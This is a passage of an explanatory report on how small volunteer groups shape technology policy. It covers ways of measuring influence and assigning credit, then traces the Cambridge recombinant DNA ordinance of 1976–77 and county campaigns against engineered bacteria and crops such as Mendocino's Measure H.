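# How small volunteer groups have and have not shaped emerging technology policy

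## What is a small volunteer group, and how can we tell whether it changed policy?

Small volunteer groups have taken part in disputes over new technology for about half a century. In the 1970s residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Later groups campaigned on engineered crops, police drones, surveillance equipment, the use of personal data and the building of data centers. Since 2023 several protest groups have campaigned on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their members are mostly unpaid and their budgets are small. Many of them start with a city or county council, where twenty people is a large turnout for a meeting.

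Some of these campaigns ended in new laws, but it is harder to tell whether those laws would have passed anyway. Sociologists and political scientists have argued about this since the 1970s without settling it, though they have found better ways to ask the question.

### Who counts as a volunteer

A volunteer group is one whose unpaid members do most of its work, even if it pays an organiser or a part-time bookkeeper. A professional advocacy organisation, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), relies mainly on paid staff to run its campaigns, even if many people pay dues to it. No agreed number separates small groups from large ones, but a small group's active members could usually fit in a living room.

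Academic research uses a much broader definition. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a review of the field by Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), counts any organisation that mobilises regular citizens for sustained political action to correct a lack of power. It includes groups that lobby, sue and hold press conferences as well as groups that march, but excludes business lobbies and professional associations. It also includes the Townsend Plan, a pension campaign that gained almost a million members in 1934. Much of what scholars know about influence therefore comes from organisations thousands of times larger than a residents' committee.

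Outside help can make it hard to tell how much a volunteer group achieved. A residents' group that gets its draft bill and legal advice from the local ACLU office is still a volunteer group, but the two share the credit. Dividing that credit means asking who wrote the text, who found a sponsor on the council, and whether each would have taken part without the other. A campaign can also have hundreds of unpaid canvassers and still depend on one wealthy donor to pay for its advertising. If it would collapse without that donor, a win is better evidence of the influence of money than of volunteers.

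Governments also appoint panels of ordinary citizens to study a technology and give advice. The panellists may be unpaid, but they are not a volunteer group, because officials chose them and set their question. Amenta and colleagues similarly warn that appointing a campaign participant to a public post differs from appointing someone who merely belongs to the population the campaign claims to represent. If a group pressed for the panel, however, the panel is something the group won.

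### The instruments

What a group can win depends on the venue, the body it asks to decide, which may be a council, legislature, court, regulator, company or electorate. In an imaginary town, for example, residents who object to police drones might be able to win different things from the council than from a court.

- If the council votes to urge the state legislature to forbid them, it has passed a **resolution**, a formal statement that usually has no legal force on others.
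- If the council forbids its own police department to fly them, it has passed an **ordinance**, a binding law of a city or county.
- If it forbids flights for one year while a committee writes rules, it has imposed a **moratorium**, a temporary legal halt.
- If the town's voters decide the matter themselves, they are voting on a **ballot measure**. A binding measure makes the ban law; an advisory one only tells the council what voters want.
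- If the state then passes a law that reserves all drone rules to itself, the town's ban falls. This is **preemption**: a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law on the same matter.

The labels can mislead. For example, a council resolution that only requests a moratorium does not halt anything. Also, only some American states let citizens put a measure on the ballot.

Small groups are particularly vulnerable to preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides local rules. Some state and national laws set a minimum and let towns be stricter, while others forbid local rules altogether. Volunteers tend to be most influential locally, so they often win at the level of government that is easiest to overrule, and an industry that has lost in several towns can reverse all of those losses by getting one state law passed.

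### Levels of influence

A group can call both an unread resolution and an enforced ban a victory in its newsletter. In 1975, two scholars published ways to tell such outcomes apart.

The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes the two measures he used. The first, acceptance, was whether a group's antagonists came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The second, new advantages, was whether the people the group spoke for gained anything during the challenge or its aftermath. Gamson called acceptance without gains "co-optation" and gains without acceptance "preemption", which is unrelated to the legal rule of the same name.

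Paul Schumaker divided the government's response to a group's challenge into five stages. In *The Success of Political Movements* (1995), Burstein, Einwohner and Hollander matched these stages to Gamson's two measures and found that Gamson had left out most of the political process between the first challenge and the final result. The table puts Schumaker's stages into plainer words.

| Level of influence | Schumaker's term | Gamson's yardstick | In the town with the drones |
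|---|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | Access responsiveness | Acceptance, roughly | The council hears the group |
| A place on the agenda | Agenda responsiveness | None | A councillor introduces a ban |
| Adoption of a measure | Policy responsiveness | New advantages | The council passes the ban |
| Enforcement | Output responsiveness | None | The police ground their drones |
| Effect in the world | Impact responsiveness | None | Aerial filming of residents falls |

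Each level probably takes more effort than the one before, and a different kind. Burstein and colleagues suggest that disruption may get a demand onto the agenda or even into law, but that enforcement may require legal and technical expertise and people who keep watching the agency. Later research fits this. Amenta and colleagues conclude that protest has most influence at the agenda stage. *When Does Government Listen to the Public?* compared US federal policy areas with many and few voluntary associations from 1971 to 2001. In areas with more associations, the president's State of the Union address followed the public's priorities more closely, but the study found no positive effect at later stages of policymaking.

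Burstein and colleagues added a sixth level to the scale, structural change, for cases in which a movement alters the political system so that later campaigns have better chances. A modest example is an ordinance that requires police to seek council approval in public before buying any surveillance equipment, because it gives residents a chance to be heard on each purchase.

A group that prevents something is also hard to place on the scale, since its success may not produce a new law. Giugni uses the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi's distinction between proactive impacts, which bring new advantages, and reactive impacts, which prevent new disadvantages. A cancelled data center is a reactive impact, and it makes sense to count the decision to cancel as equivalent to adoption.

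The scale also leaves out time. A town can enforce an ordinance for two years and then lose it to preemption, so a claim of influence needs dates. A scale based on a group's demands cannot record harm either. Campaigns can provoke a backlash, and Amenta and colleagues list repression and heavier policing among the results that are worse than failure.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Suppose the drone ban passes and the police obey it. Whether the residents caused the ban depends on what would have happened had they not acted (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. Giugni says no method can rule out for certain that the same change would have come from other social forces, a broader wave of protest, or politicians who already wanted reform, though good research design can reduce the doubt.

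Amenta and colleagues describe research by John Skrentny on the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from the rules, although the organisations that represented them had made little effort to win those benefits. White ethnic groups pressed for inclusion but failed because of how policymakers saw them. Anyone who judged influence only by whether each group got what it wanted would have credited the wrong organisations.

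The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019) says advocacy is hard to evaluate partly because several causes usually act at once, and adds that its effects do not build up in a straight line. A campaign may get nowhere for years and then succeed within weeks of an accident or an election. Crediting only the accident may be wrong if nobody would have had a draft law ready without the campaign. Amenta and colleagues found that in 47 of the 50 cases where research detected a positive effect of a movement, the effect depended on something else, such as a favourable political alignment. It is therefore often better to ask whether the circumstances would have been enough by themselves than whether the group or the circumstances caused the change.

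Even with good data, researchers may disagree about why groups succeed. Gamson concluded from his 53 groups that organisation and tactics mattered, and that groups with a single demand, a centralised structure and no internal factions did better. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same groups in 1980 and found, as Giugni recounts, that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that national crises explained when groups succeeded. Other researchers then reworked the data and mostly sided with Gamson.

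The way a study measures influence can also change its conclusion. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb compares two studies of protest and equal employment law in the United States. Burstein counted how many members of Congress sponsored the bills and found no influence from protest, while Wayne Santoro measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence.

The people involved are poor witnesses to whether a volunteer group changed policy, and their testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against their own interests. A group benefits from claiming a victory, because victories bring in members and donations, and its organisers usually believe the claim. A councillor who made up her mind months earlier may thank residents to look responsive, and a company that gave in to pressure may call it a business decision.

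Kolb points out that scholars pick strong or successful movements to study and very rarely write in-depth accounts of failures. Researchers comparing protests against nuclear power repeatedly studied countries with large movements, such as France, Germany and the United States, and seldom looked at countries where mobilisation was weak, such as Belgium and Canada. With so few weak movements to compare, they could hardly test whether strength made a difference. The bias can also hide successes, as these studies neglected Denmark and Ireland, where campaigners prevented any nuclear plants from being built.

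Amenta and colleagues tallied 54 movements or movement organisations in articles that leading sociology journals published between 2001 and 2009. They rated the influence as strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in three and negative in one. These totals partly reflect which movements researchers chose to study. For the three most prominent (labor, Black civil rights and feminism), only 3 of 24 analyses found weak influence or none. For all the others, 13 of 30 found weak, no or negative influence.

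*The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) is a broader review. It covers articles from 68 journals that estimated the effects of both opinion and organised advocacy, and concludes that most often neither influences policy, though it leaves open how plausible that is. The two reviews measure slightly different things, but the more pessimistic one seems the safer starting point for a group of thirty people.

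### Following the order of events

A single case can still yield good evidence if someone reconstructs it closely. Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher works through the sequence of events and looks for facts that distinguish rival explanations. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts such facts by what they can prove. A hoop test is one an explanation must pass to survive, though passing does not confirm it. A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, though its absence does not rule the explanation out.

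In the imaginary town, the residents form their group in March, write to the council in April to ask for a ban on police drones, and bring sixty people to a hearing in May. In June the council passes the ban by six votes to one, and the group announces that it has won. A local reporter then finds in the January minutes that the same six councillors had already voted to ban the drones and told the city attorney to draft the ordinance.

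The claim that the group put the ban on the agenda fails a hoop test, because the council acted two months before the group existed. The claim that the group caused the adoption is also seriously weakened, because the six votes were already there. It could still be partly right if, for example, the police chief lobbied hard in the spring and three of the six, enough to defeat the ban, were about to change their minds until they saw the full room. Emails in which all three admitted this would be a smoking gun. Without evidence of that kind, there is little reason to believe the claim.

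Now suppose the reporter compares the attorney's first draft with the final text. The draft did not require the police to report drone use. The June ordinance requires them to publish a yearly account of any use, in wording copied from the residents' April letter. So the group did add one clause to the law, and it may matter a good deal when somebody has to check whether the police comply. Collier stresses in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations can both be true, as they are here, since the council had decided on the ban by itself and the residents made it easier to enforce.

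We can't tell from the order of events alone what the council would have done without the group. To find out, Giugni advises comparing the town with similar towns where no group formed, and with towns where a group formed and the council did nothing.

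## How did residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, come to regulate recombinant DNA research?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the result into a host cell that would copy it. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, and people worried mainly because this bacterium also lives in the human gut. If a laboratory strain carried a gene from a tumour virus, for example, it might infect a worker, leave the building in that worker's body and cause a new disease. Nobody had good evidence on how likely this was.

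Scientists were the first to raise concerns. Park and Thacher recount in *Dealing With Experts* (1977) that in 1971 one scientist objected to a colleague's plan to insert SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, and the experiment did not go ahead. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a letter published in July 1974 by a group around the biochemist Paul Berg, which asked colleagues to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes of a type their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

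The letter led to a conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. By then most participants assumed the research would happen and discussed the conditions for it, according to the historian Robin Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). They agreed to match precautions to the estimated hazard of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American biomedical research, released guidelines based on this approach on 23 June 1976.

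The guidelines ranked physical containment from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory had controlled entry, a biohazard sign on the door and low air pressure, so that air flowed in rather than out. A P4 laboratory added air locks, showers, a change of clothes, and treatment of waste and air. The guidelines also graded biological containment, the use of host strains unlikely to spread to people. EK2 was the grade that mattered in Cambridge. The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding, so a private company could ignore them, and they gave people living next to a laboratory no say.

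### From a classified notice to a moratorium

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory inside its biology building. In February 1976 it placed a notice of a public meeting among the classified advertisements in a local paper. The notice mentioned renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

Opposition began inside Harvard. One biology professor said he would move his offices if the university built the facility, and another, Ruth Hubbard, asked whether visitors might catch something. Some objectors had ties to Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War. Its volunteers included Park, who worked in clinical trials research, and Thacher, a graduate student in biophysics. The Boston chapter had written to the Asilomar participants to demand a public role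 in the decision, and in the spring of 1976 its MIT members surveyed 150 technicians, students and others about laboratory safety.

Worried scientists then invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a Harvard committee review the plans. On 8 June an alternative weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Vellucci knew no molecular biology, but he had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. His voters in industrial East Cambridge were used to other people deciding what went on near their homes. The city manager had seen no reason for the city to get involved, but Vellucci called a hearing for 23 June, the same day the NIH released its guidelines.

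The council chamber overflowed. The MIT recording *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows Mayor Vellucci telling Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. Much of the questioning concerned who would bear the risk. Vellucci asked why Harvard should do this work in one of the country's most crowded cities when it could use a P4 laboratory somewhere remote. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor.

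Scheffler thinks these exchanges mattered more than the spectacle around them, because they turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health. Massachusetts towns had long had broad powers to stop anything that might make their residents ill, so a city council could act on a health hazard even though it had no standing to judge molecular biology.

At the first hearing, Vellucci proposed a two-year halt, then withdrew it and asked for three months, according to Gould in *City Council To Decide DNA Question Soon*. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for the three months. Later accounts, including Scheffler's, describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work. But that autumn, in *Current Opinion* (1976), Science for the People complained that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments and did not restrict lower-risk work at Harvard and MIT. The group's account is probably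 right, since it had followed the hearings closely and this limit was one of its main grievances. It also called the halt a "good faith" moratorium, which suggests that the city relied on the universities to cooperate.

### Nine residents and 75 hours of testimony

The council also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose its members. In a memorandum of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained that he wanted residents "from different walks of life". He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists and geneticists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views.

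Accounts of the board's size differ. Cambridge Day (2026) puts it at seven people, but Sullivan's memorandum names nine:

- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chair
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chair
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University
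- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- John Brusch, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker

Comunale soon gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, and Hayes took over as chair. That left eight voting members, four women and four men. None did biological research, but not all of them were new to the dispute. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

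The board met for more than four months in open and closed sessions. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, as The Harvard Crimson recounts in *Testing 'God's Law'*. The witnesses included NIH officials, leading advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The board could ask to see laboratory designs and reports from the universities' safety committees, and its members visited MIT. The board operated like a jury, and some called it a citizens' court.

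The arguments it had to weigh were also made at a public debate that drew 500 people to a Cambridge church. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, said that DNA recombines constantly in nature, that any new organism would have to compete for a place to live, and that in fifty years research organisms had infected nobody outside a laboratory. The biologist George Wald answered that the new technique could merge, overnight, organisms that evolution had kept apart. He also said that Harvard's biology building had ants, which he believed nobody could get rid of. The safety record Meselson cited was reassuring about familiar organisms, but Wald was worried about ones that did not exist yet.

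By the time of that debate, the board was setting the schedule instead of the mayor. Hayes and the university scientists agreed between themselves to extend the moratorium by three months, and Hayes presented the extension to the council as already decided. "If the mayor wants to say he's responsible, that's o.k. with me," he told a reporter, according to Strike in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*. The council approved the extension unanimously.

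In December the board recommended, also unanimously, that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many of the scientists' assurances did not rest on hard data. The board had set out to treat the case like a criminal trial, in which safety had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt, but it let the work proceed without such proof and asked for monitoring that might provide some.

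### The ordinance of February 1977

Vellucci still wanted to ban the research altogether. His amendment failed on 7 February 1977, though the margin is unclear. Park and Thacher report a six-to-five vote on an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 work, but the council had only nine members. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci then voted for the board's version, making the vote unanimous, and filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it.

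The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research. It also added rules of its own:

- It banned any experiment more hazardous than P3 containment with an EK2 host, and it required an EK2 host for all P3 work.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff, and put a technician and an outside community representative on their safety committees.
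- They had to test organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect whether the host bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses.
- A new city body, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close them down.

Another clause required researchers in Cambridge to get the city committee's approval if the NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level than it had set in June 1976. By 1978 the NIH was proposing looser rules.

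The Crimson's retrospective calls the city's rules only slightly tighter than the federal ones, while Park and Thacher called them significantly stricter. The best evidence that the rules restricted some research is a complaint from David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, who told the provost that the city forbade work he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed.

The moratorium lasted seven months but delayed research by less than that. The Harvard Crimson reported the week after the vote that MIT's laboratories had been ready only since late December and that Harvard's would not be finished until June. Even so, Harvard researchers resented the moratorium. Some said they could have pursued a discovery that a California team made in the spring of 1977.

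Enforcement soon weakened. By the spring of 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that its chair said no properly constituted body existed to apply the rules. A 1978 ordinance had also accidentally repealed the 1977 one, and the city apparently did not notice until 1980, when a company asked about opening a laboratory.

### Who changed the policy?

The main parties asked for quite different things, and none of the campaigners got what they wanted most.

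| Party | What it wanted | What it had by February 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Science for the People | A national halt to all work creating new gene combinations, including work the NIH rated as low risk | A local halt to P3 and P4 work, now over, and a public review |
| Mayor Vellucci | A ban within the city | A ban on the most hazardous experiments only |
| Harvard and MIT researchers who backed the work | Permission to proceed under the NIH guidelines | Permission, with extra city rules |
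| The review board | Research with added safeguards | All eight of its proposals in law |

The dissident scientists and Mayor Vellucci probably needed each other to get the issue onto the council's agenda. The scientists raised the objections and brought in Ackermann, and the *Phoenix* story was about their quarrel. But they had been objecting for months without any action from the city, and the hearing came two weeks after the story reached Vellucci.

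Events in Ann Arbor support this reading. In early 1976, University of Michigan faculty and local members of Science for the People raised the same objections and forced a two-day forum that drew more than 600 people. But the decision stayed with the university, whose committees approved the research almost unanimously, subject to the coming NIH guidelines. Ann Arbor had expert critics and a large audience, but Cambridge also had a mayor eager to use the city's powers. Giugni recommends this kind of comparison, although two cities can't settle the matter.

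The moratorium would have failed if one councillor had changed sides, so it is hard to single out a cause for its adoption. The newspaper story, the crowd, the expert critics and local residents' old grudge against Harvard could each have been decisive. The review board was partly a way of calming the dispute. David Clem, then a councillor, recalled in GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that the board took the issue away from Vellucci and other councillors who were grandstanding.

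The appointed board had the most influence over the law's content. It decided that the research should continue, and the council enacted its safeguards almost unchanged. The board was an official panel, not a volunteer group, but volunteers may have shaped some clauses. Science for the People had reported poor safety training and a lack of enforcement in its survey, and the ordinance addressed both. The group also testified, and Krimsky sat on the board. But no draft shows that a clause came from the group, and a nurse or an engineer could easily have thought of safety training unaided.

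Park and Thacher, who belonged to the group, were fairly modest about its role. They credited the board's critical attitude partly to a minority of local scientists who opposed the research, and thought the board might have gone further if anyone had organised the many residents who were suspicious of Harvard's plans. Because Park and Thacher were activists themselves, their account is fairly good evidence that expert dissent mattered more than popular organisation. Lay residents took part, and some picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", but it is hard to trace any particular decision to them.

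It is even harder to establish whether the rules made anyone safer. *Cambridge Day* reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research anywhere, including in places that never adopted local rules.

### Other cities, and the bills in Congress

Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate research at their universities, according to the National Library of Medicine, and similar debates took place in Princeton and elsewhere. *Cambridge Day* reports that eight other cities and two states eventually passed laws. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but biologists lobbied hard against it and the governor vetoed it in the summer of 1977, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

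The greatest threat to the Cambridge ordinance was federal legislation. Bills before Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have extended the NIH guidelines to private industry, as the review board had asked. Some scientists and drug companies who had opposed any legislation now supported it, because a federal law could override local rules like Cambridge's. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have let communities set stricter rules, while Representative Paul Rogers's bill would have required them to ask a federal official for permission.

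Harvard lobbied hard for the override. It formed a group called Friends of DNA with two other universities, and the group sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that a House committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. But a White House aide said that Cambridge seemed to have found a compromise people could live with and that the administration would hate to override it. None of the bills became law. Scientists increasingly said that they had exaggerated the danger, and Kennedy was reportedly losing interest by mid-1978.

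The Cambridge ordinance escaped federal preemption partly because Congress did not act, which its supporters could not have counted on. In the 1980s, a lawsuit over a different health rule strengthened the ordinance's legal position. A consulting firm challenged Cambridge's regulation of toxic chemicals, and the state's highest court ruled against the firm, holding that federal law did not preempt stricter local health regulations. Preemption came up again when counties tried to ban engineered crops.

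### Did the rules help the biotechnology industry?

Cambridge is now at the centre of Greater Boston's cluster of biotechnology companies, the densest in the world. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the city's biosafety ordinance, then the most restrictive in the country, unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment and anchored the industry there. If they are right, the campaign had a large effect that hardly anyone involved had wanted.

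Scheffler found support for this in the internal papers of Biogen, which in 1980 became the first commercial biotechnology company to choose a site in Cambridge. One of its executives acknowledged that the city's rules were stricter than elsewhere but preferred Cambridge to its neighbours because "the battle [...] has been fought". Biogen's inquiry revealed the accidental repeal, and the company then worked with the city on a replacement. It accepted inspections and fees but resisted a yearly permit review, which might have shut down a plant it had just spent millions of dollars building. The council passed the new ordinance in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the ordinance also made companies pay towards the enforcement staff.

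Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried cities without recombinant DNA rules. It planned a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, but 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981 and the city seemed ready to ban the work. The company then turned to Boston, where it faced angry residents and a new ordinance. It opened a laboratory there but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Two people who were at the 1976 hearings told GBH News much the same. Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, said that settled rules removed a lot of uncertainty. Clem, who later made a career of developing laboratory buildings in the city, said that companies came because the rules were in place. Both were speaking half a century later and had profited from the industry, so the company papers from 1980 are stronger evidence.

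Those same papers contain the best argument against the claim. Biogen's scientific advisers wrote that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance" and in effect required a Cambridge address. The universities were there before the ordinance, and several of Biogen's founding scientists worked at them. An investor had warned the company that the city's biohazard committee would limit what it could do. The ordinance had lapsed by 1980, so regulation in force can't have attracted Biogen. The company may have come because it believed the public argument was over, but that was only partly true. When it presented its plans, a former member of the review board said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened".

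California shows that a biotechnology cluster could form without a strict local ordinance. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, outside Berkeley. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. The San Francisco Bay Area became one of the industry's two main early centres, and in 1982 the *New York Times* attributed California's rapid growth to its looser rules.

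Buildings and money also mattered. *David Clem* (Scheffler, 2023) describes how Clem and his partners bought cheap old factories near MIT, mortgaged their own homes to convert them, and rented space to young companies at a discount. The city had reason to welcome the companies, since it had lost much of its manufacturing and a 1980 state law limiting property taxes had made it keener on commercial development. Even Vellucci changed his mind. Before a hearing in 1982, he privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there.

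Companies valued certainty because a public fight had made the future uncertain, so the ordinance may have solved a problem that the fight helped create. If nobody had objected in 1976, Biogen might have moved in next to MIT anyway and met no opposition. Somerville, however, had no such fight in the 1970s, and its residents still objected as soon as a company arrived. By then they had heard about the scientists' own warnings and the dispute next door, so it is hard to know how they would have reacted otherwise.

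The evidence supports a smaller claim than Feldman and Lowe's. The universities probably explain why the industry grew around Boston, and the settled rules helped attract some companies to Cambridge rather than a neighboring town. The rules may also have made it easier for companies to borrow. Banks and landlords asked the city for proof that a company had passed its review, because a local protest could delay an expensive building.

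This also helps explain why the rules lasted. After the 1970s the scientists who had campaigned for them mostly moved on to issues such as cloning and genetic screening. In the early 1990s the industry's trade association, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, was urging towns to adopt ordinances modelled on Cambridge's. Ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed regulations by 2024. The Cambridge committee still exists, under a slightly different name, and about 130 companies hold its permits.

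## What happened when counties tried to ban genetically engineered organisms?

Cambridge wrote its ordinance to keep engineered bacteria inside laboratories. By the early 1980s some researchers wanted to spray them on fields. The NIH had forbidden such releases in 1976, but in 1978 it let its director make exceptions. In June 1983 the director approved an outdoor test planned by Steven Lindow and a colleague at the University of California, Berkeley.

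The organism was an altered strain of *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that commonly lives on leaves. The ordinary strain makes a protein around which ice crystals form, so plants that carry it suffer frost damage sooner. The researchers deleted the gene for that protein, hoping the new strain, which the press called "ice-minus", would crowd out the ordinary one and protect crops through light frosts. An Oakland company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, wanted to sell a similar product called Frostban, and in November 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1985) gave the company permits for small field tests.

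Strains without the protein also arise naturally, and most scientists thought the tests were harmless. Critics answered that nobody had properly tested whether the bacteria could harm people or plants, and that nobody could recall them if they spread.

### The frost bacteria in Monterey County and Tulelake

The first obstacle was a lawsuit from the Foundation on Economic Trends, an advocacy organisation that the activist Jeremy Rifkin ran in Washington. In September 1983 the foundation and several other plaintiffs sued the NIH. Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, and the plaintiffs argued that the NIH had not done so. On 18 May 1984, a week before Lindow's test was due to start, a judge blocked the test and every other release the NIH might approve. On appeal, Judge Wright's opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*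 (1985) kept the block on Lindow's test until the NIH made a proper assessment, but lifted the block on other releases as too broad.

Advanced Genetic Sciences chose a strawberry patch in Monterey County for a test of genetically altered bacteria, without consulting local officials. A tree farmer named Glenn Church organised opposition among the neighbours. He complained that the EPA had called the site remote without visiting it, when there were homes within half a mile. In February 1986 the county supervisors unanimously banned such tests for 45 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Monterey County Supervisors Ban Altered Bacterium*.

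State officials threatened to sue, because California generally forbids counties to regulate pesticides, and a bacterium used to suppress other bacteria counts as a pesticide. The county's lawyer replied that a duck that eats snails is still a duck, and that counties may decide where people keep animals. The supervisors extended the ban to May and then passed a zoning rule. Monterey County's coastal version requires a permit, money set aside for damage claims, and at least a mile between the test and the nearest occupied home, unless two county officials agree to less. It also disclaims any intention to enter the field that federal and state governments regulate. The county relied on its power over land use, much as Cambridge had on its power over public health.

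By then the company was also in trouble with the EPA. Synapse's *Frosty plants* (1986) reports that the agency withdrew the company's permit and fined it $20,000 for injecting Frostban into trees on the roof of its Oakland office without permission. The company gave up on Monterey that August.

The residents probably prevented the spraying there. The company had planned to start in February, the EPA was still investigating the rooftop trees in March, and a federal court rejected Rifkin's challenge to the permit that month, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Without the county's ban, the company might well have sprayed before it lost its permit. From spring onwards, the EPA's decision would have stopped it anyway.

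Lindow planned his own test at a university field station near Tulelake, a potato-farming town of about 1,000 people close to the Oregon border. The main opposition was Concerned Citizens of Tulelake, an informal group with two principal members, Ava Edgar and Djuanna Anderson. They worried about health, while many growers worried that shoppers would avoid the region's potatoes. Supervisors in both nearby counties unanimously passed resolutions against the test. But the university, as a state agency, did not have to obey local zoning, so the counties could not use it to block the test as Monterey had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Worries Build Over the Release of Bacteria Altered in the Laboratory* (1986).

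The opponents then sued in state court. On 4 August 1986, two days before the test was to begin, a judge temporarily halted it because the university appeared not to have met California's environmental review requirements. EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment* lists the plaintiffs as Tulelake residents, Rifkin's foundation and another public-interest group, so the residents were not solely responsible for the delay.

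The campaigners delayed both tests by years and got one of them moved, but both eventually went ahead. On 23 April 1987 a judge refused to stop the company again, finding "no credible evidence" of harm. The next morning its staff sprayed a strawberry plot in Brentwood, east of San Francisco, where vandals had uprooted many of the plants overnight. Lindow planted his potatoes at Tulelake five days later. In *Testing The Future*, the science writer Yvonne Baskin (1987) blames the long delay on Rifkin's lawsuits, confusion among federal agencies, local opposition and the company's own rooftop experiment.

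The attempted bans changed how companies behaved. Nearly a year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* described a Maryland firm that, after watching what happened in California, briefed local politicians and held town meetings before its own trial. By then a second round of frost tests was under way and hardly anyone was protesting.

### Mendocino's Measure H

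American farmers began growing engineered crops commercially in the mid-1990s. In 2003 four people in Mendocino County, a wine-growing area north of San Francisco, had $1,700 from farmers' markets and a vague plan to promote organic farming. They called themselves the Mendocino Organic Network. Some of them wanted labels on engineered food, but Els Cooperrider, who owned an organic brewpub, thought it would be simpler to stop people growing it. The county supervisors declined to pass a ban, so the group collected signatures and put one on the ballot as Measure H, as Pechlaner recounts in *GMO-free America?*

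Between 150 and 200 residents worked on the campaign at any one time, and it spent about $120,000. Opponents spent about $700,000, or roughly $15 for each of the county's 47,000 registered voters, and much of that money came from the trade association CropLife America. Cooperrider said the opponents had money while the campaign had people, in the Associated Press' *Mendocino County votes to ban biotech crops* (2004). The measure passed on 2 March 2004 with 57 percent of the vote, making Mendocino the first American county to ban the growing of engineered crops.

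Credit is easier to assign here than in Cambridge, because the supervisors had already said no and the volunteers themselves put the question to the voters. No larger organisation was behind them. A statewide group, Californians for GE-Free Agriculture, initially opposed the idea because it expected the industry to respond with a state law overriding the counties. But the county suited the campaign unusually well. About 30 percent of its wine-grape sector was organic, and few local farmers organised against the measure.

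Mendocino's organisers held a workshop for people in other counties who wanted to copy them. Pechlaner lists the attempts up to 2008. Humboldt and Sonoma later voted again.

| County | Year | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
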